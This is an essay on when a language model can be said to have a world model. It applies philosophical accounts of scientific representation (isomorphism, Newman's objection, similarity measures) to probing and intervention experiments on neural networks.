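# When does a language model have a world model? Criteria from the philosophy of scientific representation

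## What it means to say that a language model has a world model

In research on language models, a world model is an internal state of the network that represents the state of something outside it, such as the position on a game board or the location of a city. Researchers attribute world models to these networks because they can recover such facts from the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Whether that is enough depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another. Philosophers of science have long debated this question about scientific models, from scale models to systems of equations, and their answers can, with some adaptation, serve as criteria for networks too.

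The idea of a world model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). Psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers all took up the idea, and they now use "world model" to mean different things.

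### Reading a network's internal states

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "Janet and Penny went to the", a well-trained model gives "store" a high probability and "purple" a low one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

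A language model turns its input into a prediction through a series of layers, as the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) describes in the lecture *Language Models as World Models*. The network gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vectors using information from other tokens, and the network uses the last token's final vector to make the prediction. The numbers at a given layer are its activations. A layer with *n* units produces *n* numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Distances in this space can reflect similarities in meaning. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) gives the example of "town" and "city", which produce neighbouring points, as do "income" and "payment" in another part of the space.

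Researchers use probes to find out what activations encode. In one of Andreas's examples, a short text lists some beakers and the coloured liquid in each, then gives instructions, such as pouring the green liquid into the second beaker and mixing. The text never states the outcome. The researchers froze a language model, fed it many such texts, and trained a single matrix to predict from the activations whether a statement like "the first beaker is empty" was true at the end. With small models from around 2019, this probe recovered the exact final state of about 75% of the beakers. The evidence that the activations encode these states is the margin of about twelve points over the 63% that anyone would get right by guessing that no beaker ever changes. A probe on a network with random weights did no better than guesses of that sort.

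A linear probe, like this one, uses only a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, typically with one or two hidden layers, and can detect patterns that no weighted sum can, such as whether exactly one of two activations is high. But if a large probe recovers the contents of the beakers, the probe may have learned to follow the story even though the language model has not. Andreas kept the probe to one matrix for this reason.

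Even a simple probe shows only that the information is there. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers intervene: they change the activations and observe the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, take a small example from 2017 work by Alec Radford and colleagues. Radford's network predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, and a single unit in it tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text. (A later study questioned how much the unit matters for prediction, without a clear result.)

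### Maps, simulators and built-in modules

The phrase "world model" is defined most precisely in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) sets out the standard picture. The environment is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*, the agent takes an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and the environment moves to a new state with probability *P*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*). The agent usually observes only part of the state, so it has to estimate the rest. A world model is a learned substitute for the transition rule *P*. As *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts it, "given a current state and an action, it predicts the resulting next state." A robot vacuum cleaner with such a model can compare several routes around a sofa without driving any of them.

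Engineers often build this kind of world model as a separate module and train it specifically for that role. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the practice from a simulator that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2018 to systems such as Dreamer, which learned how to act entirely inside its own learned simulation. Li and colleagues remark that the designers of such a system know whether it has a world model and where it is, because they decided both.

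A whole language model can also serve as a world model for a planner. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a framework called Reasoning via Planning, in which a language model predicts the next state of a situation in words and a search algorithm uses the predictions to choose a plan. This use leaves open whether the language model itself contains a world model.

Nobody builds such a module into an ordinary language model, so the disputed claim is that training on text produced something like one. Andreas sorts the possibilities by the questions people could use each to answer, and illustrates them with models of the solar system. A printed map shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the sun, and a reader can use it to work out how many Earths would fit into Jupiter's red spot. It doesn't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with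 a crank, can be used to predict that, and also to find out how long it is until the next eclipse. But its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. That takes a simulator that calculates the gravitational forces, which is much harder to build and takes more work to set up for each question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, summarises a version of this scheme whose lowest level is a look-up table, which holds memorised answers to a fixed list of questions and is useless for any others.

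Andreas placed the language models of 2024 between the map and the orrery, and somewhat higher when they could write out intermediate steps. One experiment from the lecture illustrates the limits of a map. Researchers took a model's activations for the name of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and replaced the component that encoded his job at Google with one for Apple. The model then wrote about Pichai as if he worked at Apple. But the edit did not change the activations for "Google", so a user who asked who ran Google would still get Pichai's name. In a full simulator, the edit would have changed that answer too. Andreas compares the edit to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

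Li and colleagues deliberately choose a definition that doesn't require simulation: a network can have a world model if it represents the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, even if it can't work out what an action would do. They note that the term also has much stronger uses, such as the cognitive scientist's probabilistic causal model, and they want a definition weak enough to cover both these and simpler cases. Two researchers who disagree about whether a language model has a world model may therefore disagree only about the word, because one has found a representation of the current state and the other requires the ability to simulate what actions would do. Much of the evidence about networks trained on text or game moves concerns representations of the current state, such as the board positions that researchers decoded from a network trained on Othello.

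### The parts of the claim

Anyone who says that a network represents something has to specify four things: a vehicle (the activations that do the representing), a target (what the activations represent), a mapping between the two, and a user or consumer (whatever uses the activations). An experiment with fruit shows why each is needed.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) places the names of sixteen fruits on a four-by-four grid. The language model receives only a random walk across the grid, a list of 48 to 80 fruits in which each one neighbours the one before. It then has to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit, with a few solved pairs to indicate what "right" means. Here the vehicle is the activations for the fruit names at some layer, and the target is the grid. The mapping is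 a linear probe that turns each fruit's activations into two coordinates, so that neighbours on the grid land close together. The consumer is the rest of the network, which has to turn those activations into an answer.

Matsutani and colleagues varied how many complete demonstrations, each with its own fruit arrangement, came before the question. In three Qwen3 models, the probe recovered the grid about equally well with no demonstrations and with thirty-two, but performance on the task rose with the number of demonstrations. They then erased the dimensions that the probe had found and compared the damage with that from erasing random dimensions. Relative to this control, erasing the grid did more harm when the model had seen demonstrations, so the grid was contributing more to its answers.

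Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, had earlier found that models fail the task without such demonstrations. They call such representations "inert" and conclude that inert representations do not amount to a world model. That conclusion assumes that a world model requires a consumer. If it requires only a vehicle, a target and a mapping, then the model had a world model of the grid but failed to use it.

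Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine learning engineers call almost any useful internal encoding a representation, and have good reasons to. Philosophers usually require more, because a state can track a feature of the world without having that feature as its content.

The target can also be uncertain. At Andreas's lecture, a listener asked how one could know that a probe had detected a state, such as a door being unlocked, and not something that accompanies it, such as a person walking through. Andreas replied that if two events always occur together, there may be no reason for the network to distinguish them. He also granted that a record of which beakers the word "empty" had applied to would be enough for much of the beaker task. On that reading, the activations are about words in the text. The same doubt arises for any network trained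 only on text.

### What an account of representation has to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) frames the central problem as completing the sentence "A model *M* represents a target *T* if and only if...". It then sets five conditions that any answer must meet. One, that the account explain how mathematics applies to the physical world, matters mostly for equations and theories. The other four apply directly to neural networks.

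A representation has to support surrogative reasoning, which means learning about the target by reasoning about the representation. A doctor, for example, draws conclusions about a bone from an X-ray. A mere label does not support this kind of reasoning. The probe on the fruit grid passes this test for the researchers, who can infer from the decoded coordinates which fruits are neighbours.

An account of world models must also allow for misrepresentation. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was wrong, but it was still a model of the atom. Similarly, if a story leaves a beaker empty and a network's activations encode it as full, the account should allow us to count the activations as a false representation of that beaker. A criterion that counts activations as a representation only when the probe's answer is correct rules this out.

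Representation also has a direction. A photograph represents the cracks in an aeroplane wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Correlation is symmetric, so if activations vary with board positions, board positions also vary with activations. Successful decoding therefore cannot by itself explain why the activations are about the board.

The last condition is that an account of representation should explain how models without targets work, even if it ends up denying that they represent anything. Physicists built models of the ether and chemists built models of phlogiston, though neither substance exists. The problem arises often with language models because so much text is fiction. The beakers in Andreas's experiment also existed only in the instructions.

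The Stanford Encyclopedia also separates what makes something a representation from what makes it an accurate one. A probe's score doesn't distinguish the two. If a probe does badly, the activations may not represent the beakers at all, may represent them inaccurately, or may represent them accurately in a form too complicated for the probe to decode.

### Representation for people and representation for the system

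A language model might represent the world for the people who use it, and it might also contain something that represents the world for the model itself. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the other.

The claim about people is fairly easy to satisfy. Many philosophers hold that scientific representation depends partly on a user's intentions and purposes, and users of language models have both. The most permissive view comes from Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, who argued in 2006 that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. The standard objection is that the stipulation teaches nobody anything about Madagascar. Scientists who use a language model as a model of something expect to learn from it, but even this doesn't require the language model to contain a world model. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026)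 considers how language models could help explain human language without assuming that the network and the mind are structurally similar.

Researchers who debate world models are debating the claim about the system, and in that case there is no obvious user of the representation. Mitchell observes that maps and orreries are tools, useful only to someone with the perception and intelligence to read them, and asks what plays the part of that user inside a brain or a machine. Pointing to a researcher with a probe does not answer this question, because the researcher is outside the network and the network has no access to the probe.

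Some authors think nothing could fill this role. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) maintains that a world model is an artefact "whose significance depends entirely on human interpretation and uptake", because meaning belongs to the practice of giving and assessing reasons. If so, no experiment on activations could provide evidence about whether a language model has a world model. But this view seems to rule out too much. Rats give no reasons, yet cognitive scientists explain their navigation by cells in the hippocampus whose connections mirror the layout of a place. In those explanations, the rat's brain, rather than a human interpreter, uses the map.

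Many theories of scientific models can't be applied directly to this second case, because they rely on the user to meet the conditions above. The salt shaker represents Madagascar, and not the other way round, because someone at the table meant it to. A map with a river in the wrong place is a bad map of a particular country because its maker meant to depict that country. Callender and Cohen explicitly hold that scientific representation derives from mental representation, which they leave to the philosophy of mind. If we explained a network's internal states by the intentions of a reader inside the network, we would then have to explain how the reader's own states represent anything.

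Something else must therefore give the representation a direction and make error possible. Landau and Keren appeal to the later parts of the system that use a state, and to how the state contributes to success or failure at a task. Williams similarly requires that a match between internal states and the world help explain why the system succeeds. In proposals like these, later computation replaces the interpreter, and the task replaces the interpreter's purpose.

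## Isomorphism as a test of representation

On one account, activations represent a domain when the two share a structure. This test doesn't require an interpreter, because whether two things share a structure doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It therefore applies to networks as readily as to scientific models. Most of the reasons philosophers of science give for adding further conditions to the test also apply to networks.

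### Structures and mappings

In set theory, a structure is a set of objects, called the domain, with one or more relations on it. For example, the cities Lisbon, Paris, Berlin and Warsaw form a structure with the relation "at least as far west as". This relation holds for ten ordered pairs, which match each city with itself and with every city to its east. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the objects in a structure are placeholders, and the relation is just the list of pairs for which it holds.

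Suppose that one unit in a language model has the activations 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7 for the four names, in that order. These numbers, with the relation "less than or equal to", form a second structure. An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two structures under which a relation holds between two objects in one exactly when the matching relation holds between their partners in the other. Pairing each city with its activation gives an isomorphism, because one city is at least as far west as another exactly when its number is no larger. Berlin and Warsaw are the closest neighbours in longitude but have the widest gap in activation. This does not affect the isomorphism, because the structures contain only the order of the cities and numbers, not the distances between them.

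A second unit might have activation 0 for Lisbon and Paris, and 1 for Berlin and Warsaw. If one city is at least as far west as another, its activation is still no larger. The converse fails, since Paris's activation is no larger than Lisbon's although Paris is further east. This mapping is a homomorphism. It preserves the relation in one direction but gives some cities the same activation, so the result is coarser than the original.

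A third kind of mapping, partial isomorphism, allows for gaps in knowledge. *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation* (French 2003) describes a partial relation as three lists of pairs: those for which the relation holds (*R*<sub>1</sub>), those for which it does not (*R*<sub>2</sub>), and those for which it is undefined (*R*<sub>3</sub>). A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two structures that matches *R*<sub>1</sub> pairs with *R*<sub>1</sub> pairs and *R*<sub>2</sub> pairs with *R*<sub>2</sub> pairs. Suppose a traveller's notes settle every comparison except the one between Berlin and Warsaw, and the activations for those two names vary so much between prompts that their order is also unsettled. The notes and activations are then partially isomorphic. If *R*<sub>3</sub> is empty in both structures, the mapping is an ordinary isomorphism.

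### From theories to representation

The structural view of representation grew out of a debate about scientific theories. In *A Comparison of the Meaning and Uses of Models*, Suppes (1960) started from Alfred Tarski's definition, on which a model of a theory is a possible realisation that satisfies all the theory's valid sentences. Suppes held that "model" means the same thing in physics as in logic. The semantic view of theories developed from such ideas and holds that a theory is a family of models. Bas van Fraassen added that these models are mathematical objects and so have only structure. Otávio Bueno and Steven French later preferred partial isomorphisms, which make room for idealised and unfinished theories.

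On the simplest version of the view, a model represents a target if and only if the two are isomorphic. Hardly anyone has defended this version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, representation was not the main concern of the semantic view, and critics extrapolated the simple version from what supporters of the semantic view wrote about theories. The simple version is appealing because it explains surrogative reasoning. For example, anyone who knows the mapping can conclude from the numbers 0.5 and 0.9 that Berlin lies east of Paris.

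### Where a shared structure falls short

Frigg (2006), in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*, first objects to the bare view on logical grounds. Isomorphism is symmetric, like correlation, and reflexive, since everything is isomorphic to itself. Representation is generally neither. Homomorphisms need not be symmetric, but they are still reflexive.

One structure also fits many targets. A pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit have the same mathematical structure, yet a model of the pendulum represents only the pendulum. The four activations likewise match both the cities' order from west to east and their order by average January temperature, from warmest to coldest. Adding Reykjavik, which is further west and colder than Lisbon, would separate these two candidates. Adding more cities can rule out other candidates, but nothing guarantees that only one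 will remain.

The bare view also cannot account for inaccurate representations. Suppose the activations for Berlin and Warsaw are swapped. If the mapping has to pair each city with its own activation, the isomorphism fails, and on the bare view the activations represent nothing. If any one-to-one mapping will do, we can pair Berlin with Warsaw's activation and Warsaw with Berlin's, which restores the isomorphism, so the activations count as an accurate representation.

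The remaining objection is that isomorphism holds between two structures, and a continent is not a set of placeholders with a list of pairs, so somebody has to say which structure it has. Frigg argues that physical things have no single structure. His example is the methane molecule, whose four hydrogen atoms form a tetrahedron. If we treat the corners as objects and the edges as connections, there are four objects and six connected pairs. If we treat the edges as objects and count two as related when they meet at a corner, there are six objects and twelve related pairs. Both structures describe the same shape, but they are not isomorphic. Frigg concludes that a thing has a structure only under a description.

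Even the order of the four cities depends on how we describe their positions. Maps usually cut the globe somewhere in the Pacific, which puts Lisbon first. If we measure longitude eastwards from Greenwich all the way round, Lisbon is at about 351 degrees and comes last.

One response is to look for the structure in data. In *Models of Data*, Suppes described a hierarchy of models that connects theories with experimental results. Scientists compare a theory's model with a model of the data, which has a definite structure because scientists gave it one. Critics, including Frigg, object that scientists want to represent phenomena, and that data are only evidence about phenomena. Van Fraassen replies that, for someone using a model, there is no practical difference between representing the data and representing the phenomena.

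Probing experiments follow Suppes in practice. Researchers fit a probe to a table of latitudes and longitudes, and the table's structure comes from the people who compiled it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, notes that a network's input and output layers are isomorphic to data models in this sense, because people interpret those numbers as states of a target. The layers in between have no such interpretation. Duede found no good reason to believe that, in general, their units and weights stand for individual aspects of the target, and likened networks to highly idealised models. A probe can support a more specific claim about some layer, but the researcher has to supply the target's structure first.

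### Users, targets and partial structures

Van Fraassen, Bueno and French meet most of these objections by bringing in a user. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation of their view, a model represents a target when an agent uses it to do so by proposing a hypothesis that the two are isomorphic. A hypothesis has a direction, names its target, and can be false. But, as Frigg objects, the agent's intention alone then explains why the model represents anything, and isomorphism becomes one style of representation or a standard of accuracy. The reply also doesn't help determine what a network represents for itself, since the only agents proposing such hypotheses are the researchers.

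French is more reluctant to make intention essential to scientific representation. Suppose wind and sea carved the Lorentz transformations, equations of special relativity, into a beach. French asks why the lack of an author should stop these marks from representing relativistic phenomena, since a theory is not identical with any particular marks, including Einstein's. French answers the symmetry objection by saying that we always model a phenomenon *as* something, for example a gas as a system of billiard balls. This restores a direction, but it seems to do so by bringing back someone who does the modelling.

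Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, separates a representation's content from its target. A homomorphism determines the content, or what the representation could represent, and a separate intentional or causal mechanism determines the target, or what it actually represents. Misrepresentation is then possible because the content may not fit the target. This is the most promising of the replies for networks, since a causal mechanism needs no modeller. For example, people who knew Lisbon wrote texts about it, and training on those texts shaped the network's activations for the city's name. But on this proposal, structure does not determine the target.

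Partial structures help with omissions. If a model omits some relation in the target, the relation can go into *R*<sub>3</sub>. Distortions are harder to handle because the model gets the relation wrong instead of leaving it open, as when a network firmly places Berlin east of Warsaw. Pero and Suárez (2016) compared the mappings that structuralists have proposed and concluded that each fails to cover at least one form of inaccurate representation. They add that the weakened homomorphism Bartels relies on is no longer a structure-preserving mapping.

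### Newman's objection

These difficulties arise even when we know which relations we are comparing. If we are free to choose the relations, a shared structure shows much less. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we know nothing about the unperceived physical world except its structure.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, illustrates shared structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group. Russell likewise claims that the world has a certain structure, but we don't know which relation takes the place of acquaintance. His claim amounts to saying that there is some relation *R* under which the world has the structure *W*.

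Newman objected that Russell's claim is true of every collection of the right size, so we learn from it only how many objects the world contains. In Russell's logic, a relation is just the collection of pairs for which it holds. We can therefore take any collection with as many members as *W* has objects, match the members to those objects one to one in any way, and count two members as related whenever their partners in *W* are related. The collection then has the structure *W*. For example, four coins in a pocket have the west-to-east structure of the four cities once we name one coin Lisbon, another Paris and so on.

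Dismissing such a relation as made up does not help, because real relations are just as easy to find. Newman considered this reply, and defined a fictitious relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it does. Suppose we have named four events *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and need a relation that connects the first to each of the others and to nothing else. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that does this. Russell would have to rule it out as trivial, but he had no grounds for doing so. On his own theory, we know nothing about relations between unperceived events except which events they connect, so we could not distinguish the trivial relation from the important one.

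Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his statements about structure were "either false or trivial". Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, reprint the letter and describe how Rudolf Carnap ran into the same problem. Carnap wanted to admit only "founded" relations, those that correspond to something natural that we can experience, and proposed to treat foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman reject this as absurd. Newman's own solution was to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as the causal proximity of two events. Finding the structure of the world under that relation is then a real discovery, but it requires us to know more than structure.

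The objection applies only to the claim that some relation or other produces a structure, which reduces to a claim about the number of objects. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes such a claim from knowledge that singles out one structure up to isomorphism, which is far from trivial. Frigg's methane example raises a separate problem. Newman's relations can be arbitrary lists, whereas the corners and edges of the molecule are both physically significant. Banning arbitrary relations would therefore answer Newman's objection but still leave methane with two structures.

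### Fifty places in 4,096 dimensions

A linear probe can carry out Newman's construction on a network. Suppose we record the activations for each of fifty place names at a layer with 4,096 units. These form a matrix *X* with 50 rows and 4,096 columns, and the places' latitudes and longitudes form a matrix *Y* with 50 rows and two columns. A linear probe is a matrix of weights *B*, and it fits perfectly if *XB* = *Y*. For each coordinate, this gives 50 equations in 4,096 unknowns.

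Suppose that the fifty vectors are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. The 50-by-50 matrix *XX*<sup>T</sup> then has an inverse, and we can set

*B* = *X*<sup>T</sup>(*XX*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*Y*.

Multiplying by *X* gives *XB* = *XX*<sup>T</sup>(*XX*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*Y* = *Y*. The probe places all fifty cities exactly where they belong.

The calculation doesn't depend on geography. If we shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that Lisbon gets Tokyo's coordinates and Tokyo gets Lima's, the same formula still fits without error. It would also fit fifty telephone numbers. The activations could even be replaced with random vectors, because fifty of them in 4,096 dimensions are almost certain to be independent. A perfect fit therefore shows only that the vectors are independent, which is hardly more informative than Newman's count of objects. In both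 cases, we wanted to know whether some relation among the activations matches the layout of the places, but the procedure constructs a relation to match it.

With 10,000 places, there are more equations than unknowns, so a shuffled table almost never has an exact solution. But a linear probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate would still explain about 41% of the variance in the shuffled coordinates on average, measured on the places used to fit it.

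Interventions do not remove the problem either. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers first learn a reversible mapping from the network's activations to a new set of variables, some of which are supposed to correspond to a step in the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the variables for that step from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network under fairly weak assumptions, including that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that the network solves the task.

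The experiments went further than the theorem because they also used networks that could not solve the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then picks the right one. With an eight-layer nonlinear mapping, the match between algorithm and network was nearly perfect even for language models with random weights. With linear mappings, it was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model.

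### What restores the content of a structural claim

The most common safeguard is to test the probe on held-out items. Researchers fit the probe to forty of the places and use it to predict the locations of the other ten. A probe fitted to shuffled coordinates will do no better than chance on this test, so success with the true coordinates is evidence of a regular connection between activations and locations. (Comparisons with arbitrary labels, called control tasks, use the same contrast.) But the connection may come from which words occur together in text, since *World Properties without World Models* (2026) recovered part of the same kind of information from static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. Held-out items also don't make up for an unrestricted mapping, since Sutter and colleagues scored their mappings on held-out data and the random networks still passed.

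Researchers can also fix the relations in advance. Russell could not, because he could say nothing about the relation that was supposed to structure the world. We know what latitude and distance are without looking inside a network, so we can choose them before seeing any activations, rather than search through thousands of properties for one that happens to fit. For the network, we could choose the distance between activation vectors, which we can calculate without fitting a probe. Fixing the relations in advance still doesn't show that the network exploits the correspondence.

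The third safeguard is to limit the mapping. As *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out, when researchers look for structure, the form of the probe is their hypothesis about that structure. The claim that a weighted sum of a trained network's activations gives the latitude could easily be false, but the claim that some function of them does is true of any network whose activations differ from one place name to the next.

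It is less clear where the limit should be. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that the permitted family of probes should be stable under changes of internal coordinates, since two networks can perform the same computation in different coordinates. For example, we can rotate all the activations at a layer and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. A linear probe can be adjusted in the same way and stay linear, but a probe that reads a single unit may find nothing there after the rotation. This gives a better reason than convenience for using linear probes. But some information in networks appears to be encoded nonlinearly, and a linear probe may miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. However, they found that simpler mappings sufficed as training went on, so the complexity a mapping needs is worth reporting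 alongside its accuracy.

A structural claim about a network should therefore specify the activations and the places, the relations among each, and the family of mappings allowed, all before the researcher tests new places. "The model contains a map of the world" is much too vague. A specific enough claim would be that a linear map fitted to the activations of forty city names at layer 20 will put ten other cities in roughly the right positions relative to one another.

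Stating the claim this way also leaves some room for error. If a mapping fitted to other cities works well in general but puts Berlin east of Warsaw, we can't correct the error by swapping the two cities, because the other cities have already fixed the mapping. We can say that the network has misplaced Berlin, provided we have some reason to think these activations are about Berlin. The correspondence does not supply that reason, because it would be the same if the cities represented the activations. The direction of representation and its target have to come from something else, such as the causal mechanism that Bartels proposes.

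## Similarity as a test of representation

A model can be useful without matching every relation in its target. Similarity accounts therefore replace shared structure with likeness, which comes in degrees. This suits networks, whose activations usually match a domain in some respects and not in others. But likeness is more useful for measuring how accurate a representation is than for explaining why it is a representation.

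### From resemblance to hypothesis

On the simplest similarity account, a model represents a target if and only if the two are similar. Nelson Goodman objected that similarity, like isomorphism, is symmetric and reflexive, and he also thought it was too easy to find. *Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg 2012) illustrates the second objection with a green square, a red square and a red circle. The red square is like the green one in shape and like the circle in colour, so we can't say which it resembles more until we decide whether shape or colour counts. Without such a decision, everything resembles everything else in some way, and so would represent it.

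Requiring likeness in relevant respects and to a relevant degree isn't enough either. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has no causal connection with Churchill and no intention of drawing him. Putnam concluded that the trail does not depict Churchill, however good the likeness.

The same could happen in a network. Random weights might happen to arrange the activations for colour words as the colours themselves are arranged, and we would have no better reason to say that these activations represent colours. We have more reason to say so of a trained network, because people who could see colours wrote its training texts. But that reason comes from the network's causal history, as in Bartels's proposal, rather than from the likeness.

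Like bare isomorphism, the restricted version also leaves no room for inaccurate representations, and a model of the ether has nothing to resemble.

Ronald Giere's version adds an agent, the scientist, who uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose by proposing that the two are alike in stated respects and to stated degrees. A chemist might propose that a ball-and-stick model has the same bond angles as a molecule, to within two degrees, and make no claim about colour or size. Like a hypothesis of isomorphism, the proposal has a direction and can be false. Giere's version still doesn't explain how a model can represent the ether, which doesn't exist.

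As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, the agent, rather than the similarity, now establishes the representation. Frigg made the same objection to the corresponding version of isomorphism. Giere called similarity "the most important way, but probably not the only way" in which models represent. If a model can represent something without resembling it, resemblance is at most a style of representation or a standard of accuracy. A network contains no agent like the chemist to propose a similarity, so something else has to determine what the activations are about before it makes sense to ask how closely they resemble it.

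### Counting features

Using similarity as a standard of accuracy requires a way to measure it. Psychologists often treat objects as points in a space and similarity as closeness. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found this unsuitable for many kinds of object. Distance is symmetric, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Also, if *a* is near *b* and *b* is near *c*, then *a* can't be very far from *c*. Yet Jamaica is like Cuba in its location, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, while Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all.

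Tversky replaced the points with sets of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*).

The three terms cover the features that both objects have, those that only *a* has, and those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights *θ*, *α* and *β* determine how much each term counts. If *α* is larger than *β*, the features that only *a* has lower the score more than those that only *b* has. China has more prominent features of its own, so comparing China to North Korea gives a lower score than comparing North Korea to China. This asymmetry does not account for the direction of representation, though, because China still resembles North Korea to some degree.

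Weisberg applies the idea to a model *m* and a target *t*, using a ratio that runs from 0 to 1. In its short form, it is

*S*(*m*, *t*) = *f*(*M* ∩ *T*) / [*f*(*M* ∩ *T*) + *αf*(*M* − *T*) + *βf*(*T* − *M*)].

Suppose an underground railway and a diagram of it share six features, such as the order of the stations on each line. Two other features belong only to the diagram, such as equal spacing between stations, and four belong only to the railway, such as the depth of its tunnels. If every feature counts equally, the similarity is 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. If we ignore the four features that belong only to the railway, it is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

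Changing the weights alone can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a more detailed map has nine of the railway's ten features, along with five that the railway lacks. With equal weights, the map scores 0.6 and the diagram 0.5. If omissions don't count, the diagram scores 0.75 and the map 0.64.

Weisberg accepts this and derives the weights from the scientist's goal. The full formula splits each of the three terms in two, so that attributes (a system's states and patterns) and mechanisms (the rules that generate them) have separate weights. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, places two groups on a grid and moves anyone who has fewer than 30% of their own group as neighbours. It produces segregated clusters like those in Philadelphia, but the city's residents almost certainly don't all follow one simple rule. If the goal is to show that some mechanism could produce the clusters,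 only attributes matter, and the score is

|*M*<sub>a</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>a</sub>| / (|*M*<sub>a</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>a</sub>| + |*M*<sub>a</sub> − *T*<sub>a</sub>|),

where the bars count features and the subscript *a* stands for attributes. This formula ignores omissions, so a model with a single correct attribute and no others would get a perfect score. The goal therefore has to specify which features a model must have, as well as how much they count.

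The dispute over whether a world model must simulate changes looks much like a dispute over these weights. Someone who requires simulation gives mechanisms a high weight, while attributes alone can satisfy Li and colleagues' definition. Weisberg expects reasonable disagreement about weights wherever background theory is weak, and there is little theory about what a language model's activations should resemble.

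It is also unclear what it means to share a feature. Khosrowi, in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers whether the features must be identical, quantitatively close enough, or similar enough. Each option has serious problems. If a network's activations place Paris half a degree too far north, the network and the world share a latitude only to the nearest few degrees. The third option explains similarity in terms of similarity. Fang (2017), in *Holistic Modeling*, adds that scientists commonly judge a model by maximum likelihood, which depends on how probable the model makes the data. This is hard to express as a count of matching features.

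### Comparing patterns of distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, doesn't require a list of features. The similarities among activations might be like the similarities among colours, even though a set of activations is nothing like a colour. The researcher makes one table of the similarity between every pair of items in the network and another for the same items in the target, then measures how well the tables agree. The researcher doesn't fit a mapping, so a match can't be an artefact of fitting, as it can be with a linear probe and fifty cities.

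Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied the method to colour. Colours suit it well because they are among the few things that even critics of the geometric account tend to treat as points in a space. The study tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learn from text alone by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones. For the target, the researchers used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. They kept the 18 most common terms and found each one's average position in CIELAB, a space with dimensions for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, where distances correspond to the differences people see. For the networks, they averaged activations over simple sentences such as "the skirt is red".

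Eighteen terms make 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues compared the tables with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that its similarities and CIELAB's were in the same order in about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The match was modest but real, since it disappeared when the colours were shuffled.

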